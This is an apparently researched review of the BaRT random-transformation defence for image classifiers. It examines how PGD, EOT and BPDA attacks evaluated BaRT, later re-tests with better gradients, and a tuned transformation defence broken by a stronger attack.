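The team attacked BaRT with PGD, using EOT to handle the randomness and BPDA to approximate the gradients of the transformations. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, the team used BPDA even for transformations whose exact gradients the attacker could have computed. For BPDA, the team trained small convolutional networks to approximate the transformations. Each network received the image's three colour channels, two channels with the coordinates of every pixel, and further channels with the transformation's random settings. The coordinates help with transformations such as the swirl, whose effect depends on a pixel's position. The settings let a single network approximate a transformation at any strength.

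To attack a sequence of five transformations, the attacker runs the image through them and the classifier, then sends the gradient back through the imitations one by one. The team ran EOT with 10 draws per step and with 40. The published 2018 attack on random cropping had already used 30 draws in each of 1,000 steps, so 40 was not much of an advance, although NVIDIA's article calls it "unheard of".

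### Accuracy under attack

NVIDIA reports the results below, in per cent. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first choice is the true label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true label is among its first five choices.

| Network | Clean top-1 | Clean top-5 | Attacked top-1 | Attacked top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78 | 94 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 78 | 94 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
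| ResNet-50 | 76 | 93 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 5 | 65 | 85 | 16 | 51 |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 10 | 65 | 85 | 36 | 57 |

Without an attack, BaRT lowers top-1 accuracy by 11 percentage points. Under attack, its top-1 accuracy is 36% at k = 10, compared with 0% for the same network without the defence. Sitawarin and colleagues showed in 2022 that the attack was weaker than it appeared, so the 36% is an upper limit on BaRT's robustness.

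Going from five transformations to ten more than doubled attacked top-1 accuracy, but it raised top-5 accuracy by only six points. Subtracting one from the other shows where the true label ended up, for every 100 images:

| Position of the true label | No attack | Attacked, k = 5 | Attacked, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65 | 16 | 36 |
| Second to fifth | 20 | 35 | 21 |
| Sixth or lower | 15 | 49 | 43 |

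At k = 5, the attack often pushed the true label out of first place but left it in the top five. These images account for most of the improvement at k = 10, where the true label ranked first on 20 more images and second to fifth on 14 fewer. The number of images on which the attack pushed the true label out of the top five hardly changed.

The size of the benefit from a longer sequence therefore depends on the measure. Assuming the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, its top-1 success rate on eligible images fell from 75% at k = 5 to 45% at k = 10, while its top-5 success rate fell from 40% to 33%. Top-1 is the better guide for a system that acts on a single answer, but on ImageNet some of the top-1 gain may only mean that the attack could no longer swap one breed of dog for another.

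It is odd that clean accuracy is the same at both lengths. Ten transformations damage a photograph more than five, and the network was retrained with no more than five, yet its accuracy seems not to have dropped. On small images, other researchers found that longer sequences reduced accuracy a great deal. ImageNet photographs can tolerate more damage, so the drop should be smaller, but one would still expect a point or two. The team may have measured clean accuracy once and entered the figure in both rows. If clean accuracy at k = 10 was really lower than 65%, the longer sequence reduced it more than the table suggests, though the 36% accuracy under attack would still stand.

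Ten transformations did better than five against this attack, but two lengths are too few to show whether the benefit was already fading at eight or would have continued to fifteen. A longer sequence also weakens the attack. At k = 10 the gradient may have to pass through ten imperfect imitations of the transformations instead of five, and their errors accumulate. Attacked accuracy could therefore rise with k even if the defended network became no harder to fool.

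### Larger budgets and targeted attacks

Raff and colleagues also raised the perturbation budget to 32/255, an eighth of the brightness range and a level they describe as previously untested. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that accuracy fell only a little as the budget grew and never reached zero, and takes this as a sign of strength. On this evidence, it ranked BaRT among the best defences available even in 2023, a year after Sitawarin and colleagues had re-tested BaRT.

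A failing attack would also produce a nearly flat curve. Every image within a budget of 8/255 is also within a budget of 32/255, so the best attack at the larger budget must do at least as well, and it usually does much better. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker could turn every photograph into the same plain grey rectangle, reducing accuracy to the level of guessing. If accuracy barely changes when the budget quadruples, the defence may be unusually strong, or the attack may be using the larger budget poorly. Later findings about the attack fit the second explanation better.

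The team tried two targeted attacks on transformation sequences of different lengths. The more transformations BaRT applied, the less often the attacks succeeded, and at k = 10 their success rate was 0%. Athalye and colleagues' targeted attack on random resizing and padding had succeeded every time. NVIDIA's article concludes that an attacker cannot force BaRT into an error of the attacker's choice, such as making a car's software read a stop sign as a 60 mph sign.

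That conclusion holds only for these two attacks. The success rate of targeted attacks can also fall to zero while the classifier still makes many mistakes, and those mistakes can be dangerous too. For example, a car that mistakes a stop sign for a mailbox may fail to stop. At k = 10, BaRT's first choice under the untargeted attack was wrong on 64 of every 100 images, including about 35 that it would have gotten wrong without the attack.

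### The "24 times" comparison

Raff and colleagues say in their abstract that BaRT improves accuracy by up to 24 times over previous work. According to the caption of NVIDIA's table, this is the ratio of BaRT's top-1 accuracy under attack at k = 10 (36%) to that of the adversarially trained Inception v3 (1.5%). The same comparison gives about 11 for k = 5, and about 10 for top-5 accuracy at k = 10.

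The ratio is large mainly because the adversarially trained Inception v3 scored only 1.5%, less than one percentage point above the 0.7% it scored with no defence. BaRT is 51 times as accurate as the undefended Inception v3, and its ratio to the undefended ResNet-50 it was built on is infinite, because that network scored 0%. BaRT classified about 35 more images in every 100 correctly than the adversarially trained network did. This difference is more informative than the ratio, but it still compares two different networks.

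Adversarial training can do much better than this baseline. Sitawarin and colleagues used Mądry and colleagues' method to train a network on Imagenette. Under attack with a budget of 16/255, it classified 37.10% of images correctly, while a normally trained network got none right. Imagenette's ten classes are far easier than ImageNet's thousand, so the same accuracy can't be assumed on ImageNet, but the result shows that the method can add tens of percentage points on photographs of this kind.

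Clean accuracy also suggests that the baseline was weak. On Imagenette, adversarial training lowered it from 95.41% to 78.25%. In NVIDIA's table, the adversarially trained Inception v3 has the same clean accuracy as the ordinary one, 78%, so the training seems to have changed the network very little. This is probably because it used weak attacks, perhaps single-step ones. Networks trained this way can resist those attacks and still fail against PGD.

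NVIDIA's article attributes this to scale, saying that adversarial training does not seem to work on problems as large as ImageNet. There were few strong networks to choose from in 2019, so it was fair to compare BaRT with a weak one. But the factor of 24 then reflects how poor the alternatives on ImageNet were at the time as much as how good BaRT was.

### The cost of an attack

BaRT's designers also argued that breaking the defence would take too much computation, though they did not claim it was unbreakable. According to NVIDIA's article, applying several transformations took the defender a few hundred milliseconds per image, while the computation the attacker needed grew disproportionately. Running all the team's attacks took almost a year of computing time on a DGX, NVIDIA's server with several graphics processors, so the team spread the work over hundreds of jobs, each with four processors.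 The article compares this to cryptography, where a system can be breakable in principle as long as breaking it takes so many resources that nobody would try.

The year of computing went into evaluating the defence on many images, with several sequence lengths and several kinds of attack. Fooling the classifier once takes much less. If each random sequence takes 0.3 seconds to apply, and the attack draws 40 sequences in each of 1,000 steps, the transformations take 12,000 seconds, or three hours and twenty minutes, for one image. The same attack on a thousand images would take 139 days on one machine. The computing time is therefore a serious obstacle for researchers who want to test BaRT properly, but a small one for an attacker who needs to alter only one image.

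The comparison with cryptography is also weaker than it sounds, because an attacker using EOT does not have to try every sequence of transformations. Adding one bit to a secret key doubles the number of keys that an attacker must try, with almost no extra work for the user. Going from five transformations to ten multiplies the number of BaRT's sequences by almost 1,600, but it only makes each draw take about twice as long, for both attacker and defender. The attacker's work would grow disproportionately only if longer sequences also required many more draws, which again depends on how much the gradients differ between draws.

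## Re-tests of BaRT with better gradients, 2022 to 2025

In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and attacked it using several kinds of gradient to find out how much of its apparent robustness was due to the 2019 attack approximating the transformations poorly.

### The rebuilt defence

The experiments used Imagenette and a ResNet-50 that was trained on ImageNet and then retrained for 30 epochs on transformed images. The defence applied ten transformations to each image. The attack was PGD with EOT, with 40 steps of 4/255 and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The reported accuracy is for 1,000 attacked test images, averaged over ten runs of the defence.

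Their pool of transformations was nearly the same as BaRT's. They left out seam carving because of a patent, non-local means denoising because it ran too slowly, and wavelet denoising because the implementation was incomplete. They replaced the rounding in JPEG compression and colour precision reduction with smooth versions, so both count as differentiable here. That left four transformations without a usable gradient: histogram equalisation, adaptive equalisation, contrast stretching and Chambolle denoising.

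The table gives accuracy for the full pool and for a version of BaRT with only the differentiable transformations.

| Gradient used by the attacker | Full pool | Differentiable only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained stand-ins for most transformations, identity for a few (BPDA) | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where available, BPDA for the rest | 25.24% | 26.06% |

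Within each column, only the attacker's gradient changes. On the full pool of transformations, the BPDA attack used in 2019 left 52% of images correctly classified, and an attack using exact gradients where they exist left 25%. Among images that the classifier got right before the attack, the success rate rose from about 41% to 71%. More than half of the robustness measured with BPDA was therefore due to the weakness of the attack.

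The identity row is the strongest evidence against the 2019 evaluation. Treating every transformation as if it did nothing requires no training, yet it beat the trained approximations by 16 points on one pool and 24 on the other.

The 25% is an upper limit because the attack ran for only forty steps. In the same paper, a stronger attack on a tuned defence took more than a thousand steps before accuracy began to level off. The 25% is also below the 37.10% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training reached on Imagenette at the same budget. A later variant called TRADES reached 33.19%, with a clean accuracy of 87.43%, about the same as BaRT's. Those networks were ResNet-34s, so the comparison is not exact.

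### Why the trained stand-ins failed

A network can closely match a transformation's output without matching its gradient, although NVIDIA's article justifies BPDA by saying that if the outputs are close, the gradients should be too. For example, a transformation might leave a pixel value u unchanged while the network approximating it computes u + 0.01 sin(1000u). The two outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the network's slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000u), which ranges from −9 to 11. Wherever that slope is negative, the attacker moves the pixel the wrong way.

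A trained network is unlikely to be that jagged, but Sitawarin and colleagues, like the BaRT team, trained their stand-ins only to match outputs. The outputs did not match very closely either. The mean squared error per pixel was below 0.01, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. With an error near that limit, a pixel would typically be off by 0.1, or about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is more than the attacker's budget of 16.

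The paper offers four possible explanations for the poor gradients, one of which is the stand-in's architecture. The stand-in has five layers in which each pixel depends on neighbours up to two pixels away, and one layer in which each pixel depends only on adjacent pixels. An output pixel can therefore depend only on input pixels within 11 pixels in each direction (5 × 2 + 1), but the image is 224 pixels wide.

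Suppose a crop keeps the top-left quarter of the photograph and enlarges it to full size. The output pixel in column 200 should then show what was in column 100, which is far beyond the network's reach. Column 22 should show what was in column 11, which is just within reach. The network can therefore imitate this crop only in the top-left corner, in an area about 22 pixels square, or about 1% of the picture. The extra input channels don't help because they give pixel coordinates, not the colours of distant pixels. Mild crops are less of a problem, since a centred crop 202 pixels wide moves nothing by more than 11 rows or columns.

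Training may also have stopped at a poor solution, even for transformations that the architecture could imitate. The stand-ins were trained only on untransformed images, but in a sequence of ten transformations, the last nine receive images that earlier ones have altered. Their stand-ins therefore have to process swirled, noisy or discoloured images unlike any in their training.

The remaining explanation is that errors accumulate. The attacker multiplies the gradients of all ten steps together, so one bad stand-in could make the final gradient inaccurate. Suppose each stand-in turns the gradient away from its true direction by an angle whose cosine is 0.9. If the errors are independent, the cosines roughly multiply in an image with 150,000 values, so the overall cosine is 0.59 after five transformations and 0.35 after ten. If one of the ten stand-ins has a cosine of 0.1 instead, the overall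 cosine falls to 0.04.

No experiment separated these explanations, but the results in the table help narrow them down. Limited reach cannot explain why the trained stand-ins did worse than the identity function, which has even less reach because each output pixel depends on only one input pixel. Accumulated error fits better, because each imperfect network in a chain of ten distorts the classifier's gradient, while the identity function passes it back unchanged.

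A single bad stand-in may not be enough to ruin the attack, though. The attack that reached 25% still used BPDA for the four non-differentiable transformations. If the defence draws ten of the 25 transformations at random, about 89% of sequences include at least one of those four, and the average sequence includes 1.6. Either the BPDA stand-ins were fairly good, or EOT's averaging works despite one or two bad ones.

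In a poster, Sitawarin and colleagues say that one reason BPDA fails is that its error grows with the number of transformations. This supports the suspicion that part of BaRT's 2019 gain from longer sequences came from the attack getting weaker. The size of that part is unknown because their re-test used only sequences of ten transformations.

They recommend that random defences use only differentiable transformations until someone finds a reliable attack for the others. This advice is mainly about measuring robustness. A defender might still want non-differentiable transformations because they obstruct an attacker, but on this evidence they do so only slightly.

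### Twenty-one transformations or twenty-five

The same table contains a test of pool size, with the sequence length fixed at ten. The paper's table gives 26 transformations for the full pool and 21 for the differentiable one, but its appendix lists only 25, which leaves 21 after the four named above are removed. The full pool therefore had four or five extra transformations, none of them differentiable.

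The four extra transformations did not measurably improve robustness. Accuracy under the best attack was 25.24% with the larger pool and 26.06% with the smaller one. This 0.8-point gap is too small to interpret, because the error margins of about 0.2 points leave out chance differences between training runs. If BaRT draws freely from its pool, the extra transformations raise the number of ordered sequences about ninefold, from 1.3 trillion to 11.9 trillion.

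The attacker had exact gradients for every transformation in the smaller pool but needed BPDA for four in the larger one. This should have made the larger pool look stronger, yet it did not score higher. Sitawarin and colleagues say they lacked the time to write differentiable versions of two of the four, contrast stretching and Chambolle denoising. With those, the larger pool would probably have scored lower. However, a longer attack might have lowered both scores, and not necessarily by the same amount.

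The larger pool did 4.8 points worse under the identity attack, which is a fairer comparison in one respect because it treats both pools alike. This may be because extra transformations such as contrast stretching and histogram equalisation can enlarge small differences in brightness, including those introduced by the attacker. The sequence length was also fixed, so each extra transformation took the place of another, perhaps a swirl or a crop that would have disrupted the attack more.

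These results come from modestly enlarging an already large pool with transformations that mostly adjust contrast. They are weak evidence about the effect of going from five kinds of transformation to twenty, or of adding a kind of distortion that the pool lacks.

### Why the figures do not line up with those of 2019

The 25% on Imagenette is not comparable with the 36% that BaRT's designers reported on ImageNet, because ten classes are much easier to tell apart than a thousand. The difference in difficulty shows in clean accuracy, which was 88% for the rebuilt defence and 65% for the original.

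The defences also differed, because Sitawarin and colleagues did not have the original code or weights. Their version used a slightly different pool of transformations and a different retraining schedule, and it probably averaged class probabilities, whereas the original used a majority vote.

The slides that Sitawarin and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML give the figure 36% for two different results. The first is the original claim. The second, in a simplified table, is the full pool's result under the identity attack on Imagenette, so it does not confirm the first. The slides omit the stronger attack, which reduced the full pool's result to 25%.

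Only the ranking of the attacks carries over from Imagenette. The BaRT paper used the weakest of the gradients in the table, with the same architecture for its stand-ins, so its 36% is very likely too high. Estimating the true figure would require running the better attack on a retrained ImageNet classifier.

### BaRT on ImageNet again, 2025

Guesmi and Shafique returned to ImageNet in *DRIFT*, using BaRT as a baseline for their own defence. Theirs appears to be the only re-test of BaRT from 2025 or 2026. They put BaRT in front of two convolutional networks, like those in the earlier experiments, and two vision transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-B/16, which cut an image into patches and process them together. The adaptive attacks ran for 40 steps at a budget of 4/255, with the identity function as the stand-in and five EOT draws per step.

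| Classifier with BaRT | No attack | Adaptive PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 50.79% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 | 61.38% | 11.23% | 9.4% |
| DeiT-S | 74.07% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.78% | 7.31% | 4.67% |

This is close to a complete failure, at a quarter of the budget used on Imagenette. But the BaRT tested was weaker than the 2019 version. The table of adaptive attacks does not state the sequence length, but its clean accuracies on all four classifiers match the paper's other results for k = 5, not k = 10.

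The classifiers also seem not to have been retrained. The paper describes BaRT as transformations applied when the classifier is used, and mentions no retraining. The clean accuracies also suggest this, since ResNet-v2-50 scored 51% with five transformations, while the retrained ResNet-50 of 2019 scored 65%. A network that has never learned from swirled or discoloured photographs is already close to misclassifying many of them, so a small perturbation can be enough to cause an error. The result shows that BaRT without retraining fails on ImageNet, but not how much accuracy a retrained version would lose.

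The PGD column is safer to rely on than the AutoAttack column. AutoAttack normally stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, which works for a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same image. But if a random defence misclassifies an image one time in ten, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 tries is over 99%, even with no perturbation. Guesmi and Shafique do not specify whether they counted any such mistake as a success. If they did, the AutoAttack figures would be too low.

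However, five draws per step is not many, and using more might have reduced BaRT's PGD figures. Against the paper's own defence, at the same budget, raising the number of draws from five to twenty lowered accuracy from 57.62% to 38.57%.

They compared sequence lengths only against an attacker who knew the classifier but was unaware of the defence:

| Classifier | No attack, k = 5 | No attack, k = 10 | PGD, k = 5 | PGD, k = 10 | AutoAttack, k = 5 | AutoAttack, k = 10 |
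|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 50.79% | 38.10% | 23.28% | 24.34% | 12.70% | 9.52% |
| Inception-v3 | 61.38% | 50.79% | 27.51% | 29.63% | 8.77% | 6.45% |
| DeiT-S | 74.07% | 63.49% | 28.57% | 35.45% | 29.57% | 31.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.78% | 54.50% | 31.22% | 33.33% | 26.98% | 30.16% |

Doubling the length of the transformation sequence lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 14 points on every classifier. Accuracy under PGD rose by one or two points on three of them and by seven on DeiT-S. Under AutoAttack, it rose on the two transformers and fell on the two convolutional networks. In the 2019 results, accuracy under attack had risen by 20 points with no loss of clean accuracy, but that network had been retrained.

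These differences are probably within the noise. All eight clean accuracies for BaRT correspond to whole numbers of images out of 189 (50.79% is 96 of them), which suggests a very small test set. With 189 images, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about seven points either way, and a one-point gain is about two images. Some of the paper's other results are also hard to explain, such as ResNet-v2-50 with JPEG compression at quality 50 scoring 44.97% without an attack and 65.61% under the FAB attack. The loss of clean accuracy from longer sequences is large and consistent enough to believe, unlike the gains under attack.

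## A search for the best set of transformations, 2022

BaRT's designers did not explain why they picked their 25 transformations or how they set the strengths, so the poor results with better gradients might mean only that they had chosen badly. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this possibility by searching for the most robust random transformation defence they could build, then attacking it as hard as they could.

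### Thirty-three transformations and their settings

The search began with 33 transformations in seven groups, all with usable gradients. Of these, 21 came from BaRT, counting each kind of noise separately, and 12 were new.

| Group | Number | Not in BaRT |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 7 | Erasing a random box; uniform noise |
| Blur | 4 | Motion blur |
| Colour space | 8 | None |
| Edge detection | 2 | Laplacian filter; Sobel filter |
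| Lossy compression | 3 | None |
| Geometric | 5 | Affine transformation; horizontal flip; vertical flip |
| Stylisation | 4 | Colour jitter; gamma; sharpening; solarising |

An affine transformation can rotate, shift, stretch or slant the picture. Solarising inverts bright pixels, gamma correction lightens or darkens the mid-tones, and the two edge filters leave mostly outlines.

Each transformation has up to two settings: the probability p that the defence applies it after drawing it, and its strength a, such as the size of a rotation. That makes up to 66 numbers to choose. Sitawarin and colleagues cut this to at most 33 by tuning only one setting per transformation. They tuned the strength if it could vary, fixing p at 1, and otherwise tuned p, as with the horizontal flip, which has no strength. Even so, trying just three values for each of 33 settings would mean 5.6 quadrillion combinations.

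They used Bayesian optimisation instead, a search method for cases where each trial takes a lot of computation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the adversarial accuracy of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The next trial uses settings where the predicted accuracy is high or very uncertain. If strong JPEG compression has done well in ten trials, for example, most later trials will use strong compression and vary the other settings, but a few will return to weak compression in case the model is wrong.

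In each trial, the researchers trained a network on transformed images, attacked it and recorded its adversarial accuracy. To reduce the computation, they trained for fewer epochs than usual, on 20% of the Imagenette training images or 10% of those in CIFAR-10. They then attacked 200 images, using 100 steps with ten draws each. On Imagenette, one trial typically took almost an hour on a graphics card, and a search of up to 160 trials took about two days on two cards.

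The method works poorly with whole numbers, so they tried different values of K and k by hand. To reduce K, they searched several subsets of the pool and used the results to start a new search. They then removed the transformations whose probability or strength ended at zero, since these do nothing, and searched once more.

### The tuned defence

The final Imagenette defence applies up to 14 transformations from a pool of 18. The pool contains colour jitter, gamma, sharpening, solarising, erasing, Poisson noise, salt noise, Gaussian blur, median blur, motion blur, both edge filters, both flips, affine transformations, JPEG compression, reduced colour precision and the Fourier perturbation.

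Of the 18 transformations kept, only seven came from BaRT, and the other 11 were among the 12 new ones. All eight colour-space transformations were removed, along with the swirl and the random crop. The defence has about 267 trillion possible ordered sequences, 22 times as many as BaRT at k = 10 under the most generous count.

The tuned defence did much better than the rebuilt BaRT against a short attack. PGD with EOT, using exact gradients, lowered the accuracy of the differentiable version of BaRT to 26% in 40 steps. The same kind of attack left the tuned defence at 82% after 50 steps, with the same budget and dataset. The networks differed (a ResNet-50 for BaRT and a ResNet-34 here), and the step sizes may have too, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so by this measure BaRT's transformations were badly chosen.

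But the search had scored every candidate with a short attack. An attack of 100 steps can fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack needs more steps, and the score is the same in both cases. A search like this can therefore favour transformations that only slow an attack down.

### Why random transformations slow an attack

Let h(δ; θ) be the loss for a perturbation δ under one random draw θ, and let H(δ) be its average over all draws. The attacker wants to raise H but can only estimate its gradient from a few draws. The variance of that estimate has a bound σ² if

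$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\,\|\nabla h(\delta;\theta) - \nabla H(\delta)\|^2\,\big] \le \sigma^2$$

For a smooth, convex problem and a suitable step size, a standard result puts the error after T steps at

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

The error is the gap between the loss the attacker has reached and the best attainable loss. For illustration, if all the constants are 1, the attacker reaches an error of 0.01 in 100 steps without noise (σ = 0), in about 2,500 steps with σ = 0.5, and in about 10,000 with σ = 1. Halving the noise therefore lets the attacker reach the same error in about a quarter of the steps.

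Averaging m independent draws divides σ by √m, so the noise term becomes σ/√(mT). It depends only on m times T, the total number of gradients the attacker computes. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that fifty steps with one draw each did as well as ten steps with five draws each.

In this formula, noise delays the attacker, but the error still goes to zero as T grows, and σ has no effect on the highest loss the attacker could eventually reach. A defence whose only advantage is noisy gradients would make the attack take longer without making the classifier robust.

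The formula is only a rough guide because the real problem is non-convex and constrained, as Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge in their slides. Their attacks also use the signs of gradients, while the formula is for ordinary gradient steps.

They measured the noise by comparing the signs of gradients from different draws. Each sign is +1 or −1, so the variance for a pixel is about 1 minus the square of the average sign. A variance of 1 would mean that the draws agree no more often than coin flips. They measured 0.97 with the transformations in random order. If all pixels behaved alike, the sign from a single draw would match the more common sign only about 59% of the time.

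### A stronger attack

In each step, the standard attack averages gradients from ten draws, each with its own selection and order of transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues first improved the attack by using the same selection and order for all the draws in a step, varying only the strengths and which transformations the defence skipped. This change alone cut adversarial accuracy from 70.79% to 51.44%. The variance fell from 0.97 to 0.94, which raises the agreement between draws from about 59% to 62%.

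It is not obvious why this helps so much. Ten draws of one sequence should give a worse estimate of the overall gradient than ten draws of different sequences, because they provide less information about the other sequences. The lower variance shows only that gradients agree within one sequence, not across the whole defence. Perhaps each step now makes definite progress against one sequence, and this progress adds up over many steps, whereas averaging ten conflicting gradients gives a step that does little against any sequence.

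The next change was to the loss. Standard EOT calculates the cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the results. The new attack averages the logits first and then uses

$$L = \max_{j \neq y} F_j - F_y$$

where F is the vector of average logits and y is the true class. L is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the right one.

One advantage of this loss is that it treats confident and unconfident answers alike. Suppose there are two classes, and the right class leads by 6 in one draw and trails by 2 in another. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is 0.0025 in the first draw and 0.88 in the second. Standard EOT therefore gives about 350 times as much weight to the draw that already fools the classifier, while the new loss weights both draws equally.

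They also borrowed a technique from transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on one network and uses it against another. They treated each random draw as a separate network and the defence as a huge collection of them, so the attacker can optimise against only a few and needs the result to work on the rest. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EOT in general the same way, with the attacker optimising against an average of many draws and the defence then using a fresh one. The mismatch should be smaller for the 2022 defence, because it averages 20 runs for each answer.

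Of the four transfer techniques tested, only the skip gradient method helped consistently. A residual network such as ResNet passes its signal both through blocks of layers and along shortcuts around them. The method halves the gradient flowing back through the blocks, so the shortcuts count for more.

The table shows adversarial accuracy on the tuned Imagenette defence with ten draws per step.

| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
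|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 82.34% | 73.36% | 71.70% |
| Cross-entropy on average probabilities | 82.37% | 71.05% | 65.06% |
| New loss on average logits | 80.67% | 66.11% | 58.26% |
| New loss and skip gradient method | 80.10% | 63.75% | 51.68% |

Standard EOT barely improved between 200 and 800 steps. More draws did not help either. At 200 steps, accuracy was 74.8% with five draws, 74.5% with ten and 76.1% with twenty. Researchers often check whether an attack has converged by adding steps and draws. Here both checks would have suggested that the defence was about 70% robust, even though a better attack could reduce its accuracy to 6%.

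These figures also complicate the explanation based on variance. If noise were the only obstacle for standard EOT, quadrupling the number of draws should have strengthened the attack, as it did with the new loss, where accuracy fell from 70.7% to 62.5%. The stronger attacks had less noisy gradients in every comparison Sitawarin and colleagues plotted, but they also differed in other ways, such as how they weighted the draws.

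The last change was to add momentum. The attacker follows a running total of gradients rather than only the latest one, and shrinks the total a little at each step. If it shrinks by 10% per step, a gradient from ten steps ago still has about a third of its original weight. Random errors tend to cancel in the total, while a consistent direction builds up. The best rate of shrinkage varied from one setting to another, so the attack used AggMo, an optimiser that averages several totals with different rates (six in this case).

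Adding momentum lowered accuracy to 6.34%. Without it, the new loss and the skip gradient method had lowered accuracy to about 51%, while AggMo without the new loss had lowered it to 23%. Momentum was probably the most important of the three, though accuracy fell below 10% only when the attack used all of them. Accuracy began to level off only after more than a thousand steps, and Sitawarin and colleagues recommend at least a few thousand in their slides.

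### Results on Imagenette and CIFAR-10

They ran a tuned defence on each dataset, with a budget of 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| Standard EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

AutoAttack did worse than standard EOT on both datasets, although it is one of the strongest attacks on deterministic classifiers. One reason is that it usually stops after the first misclassification, which may come from a single unlucky draw of transformations. AutoAttack's special mode for randomised classifiers did even worse, leaving accuracy on Imagenette at 88.62%, almost the same as with no attack.

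On Imagenette, the new attack lowered accuracy by 64 points more than standard EOT did, but on CIFAR-10 the difference was only four points. Noisy gradients and a poor loss therefore seem to explain most of the apparent robustness on Imagenette but little of it on CIFAR-10. The remaining 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is more likely to reflect real robustness, though a better attack could still lower it.

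On Imagenette, the attacker had a larger budget and larger images, with 49 times as many pixel values to change. These advantages probably explain only part of the gap. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was tested with the same budgets and image sizes, and its adversarial accuracy was only eight points lower on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, compared with 24 points for the random transformations.

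The transformations themselves probably matter too. Compared with an ordinary network, they lowered clean accuracy by 14 points on CIFAR-10 but only six on Imagenette. This suggests that they distorted the small CIFAR-10 images more, perhaps enough to hide part of the attacker's perturbation along with part of the picture.

The search may have widened the gap as well. On Imagenette, a candidate could score well in a 100-step attack just by making the gradients noisy. On CIFAR-10, where standard EOT did almost as well as the best attack, noisy gradients gave less protection, so a candidate had to make the classifier less sensitive. This is a guess, since Sitawarin and colleagues did not vary one factor at a time. The two experiments also used different networks, a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet for Imagenette and a smaller ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10.

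### One group at a time

They also tested each of the seven groups alone on Imagenette. The attack ran for 200 steps of 20 draws each, using the new loss, the skip gradient method and the Adam optimiser.

| Only group used | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80.93% | 8.35% |
| Lossy compression | 83.56% | 3.56% |
| Geometric | 88.42% | 0.83% |
| Colour space | 94.40% | 0.00% |
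| Blur | 97.32% | 0.00% |
| Edge detection | 97.64% | 0.00% |
| Stylisation | 98.31% | 0.00% |

The three groups that lowered clean accuracy most were the only ones with any adversarial accuracy left, and they ranked in the same order on both measures. Transformations that the network could easily learn to handle gave no protection on their own. Sitawarin and colleagues do not rely much on the ranking, because a longer attack would probably reduce the three remaining groups' adversarial accuracy to zero too.

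The tuned defence mixes transformations from six groups. Against an attack with 200 steps and 20 draws, its accuracy was 59.61%, about seven times that of noise alone. The comparison is rough because the attack on noise alone used Adam, which includes momentum, while the attack on the mixture had no momentum. Even so, mixing different kinds of transformation very likely made a short attack much harder. The full attack reduced the mixture's accuracy to 6.34%, below the 8.35% that noise alone kept against 200 steps. On Imagenette, the mixture therefore mostly delayed the attack's success. Nobody ran the full attack on noise alone, so the mixture may still have a small lasting advantage.

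The table also helps explain why adding a transformation can have so little effect. A stylisation or a blur gives no protection against an attack when used alone, but it may make the gradients noisier when combined with other transformations. This is probably why the search kept all four stylisations and both edge filters.

### Longer sequences on CIFAR-10

The main evidence against a plateau is a CIFAR-10 experiment in which Sitawarin and colleagues varied the sequence length k. They kept the full pool of 33 transformations, ran a separate Bayesian search for each k, and trained all the resulting defences in the same way. Longer sequences generally raised adversarial accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

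This search used separate settings for each sequence length, which is an advantage over the 2019 comparison of five transformations with ten. Strengths that suit a sequence of three transformations may destroy the image in a sequence of twelve. If a researcher leaves them unchanged, robustness may stop rising only because the longer sequence is badly tuned.

Tuning each sequence length separately also makes the experiment less likely to show a decline in robustness. A long sequence can roughly imitate a short one by skipping most of its transformations or applying them weakly, so a perfect search would seldom find a longer sequence less robust. Because k is only an upper limit, the number of transformations that noticeably changed each image may have risen more slowly than k. The experiment is better evidence that well-tuned longer sequences can help than that adding transformations to an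 existing defence will help.

The attack may also have become weaker as the sequences got longer. If a longer sequence makes gradients noisier, a fixed number of steps will leave more images correctly classified even when the classifier is no harder to fool. The search procedure ends with a test on 1,000 images using what the authors call "a strong attack", but their discussion of sequence length does not specify how many steps or draws it used. Such weakening would be a serious problem on Imagenette. It matters less on CIFAR-10, where the standard and improved attacks differed by only four points on the final defence, although nobody has checked whether the difference is as small at every length.

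The gain in adversarial accuracy is in one way more convincing because clean accuracy dropped. Mistakes on clean images tend to lower adversarial accuracy too, so the attack success rate must have fallen by more than the gain alone would suggest. But the search maximised only adversarial accuracy, and a defender who also cares about unattacked images might choose a shorter sequence than the one that scored highest.

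Sitawarin and colleagues ran no comparable experiment on Imagenette. They chose k = 14 after trying several values, but they do not report the results for the others. Their search also used short attacks, so the choice does not show that 14 transformations are more robust than seven on large images.

### Adding adversarial training

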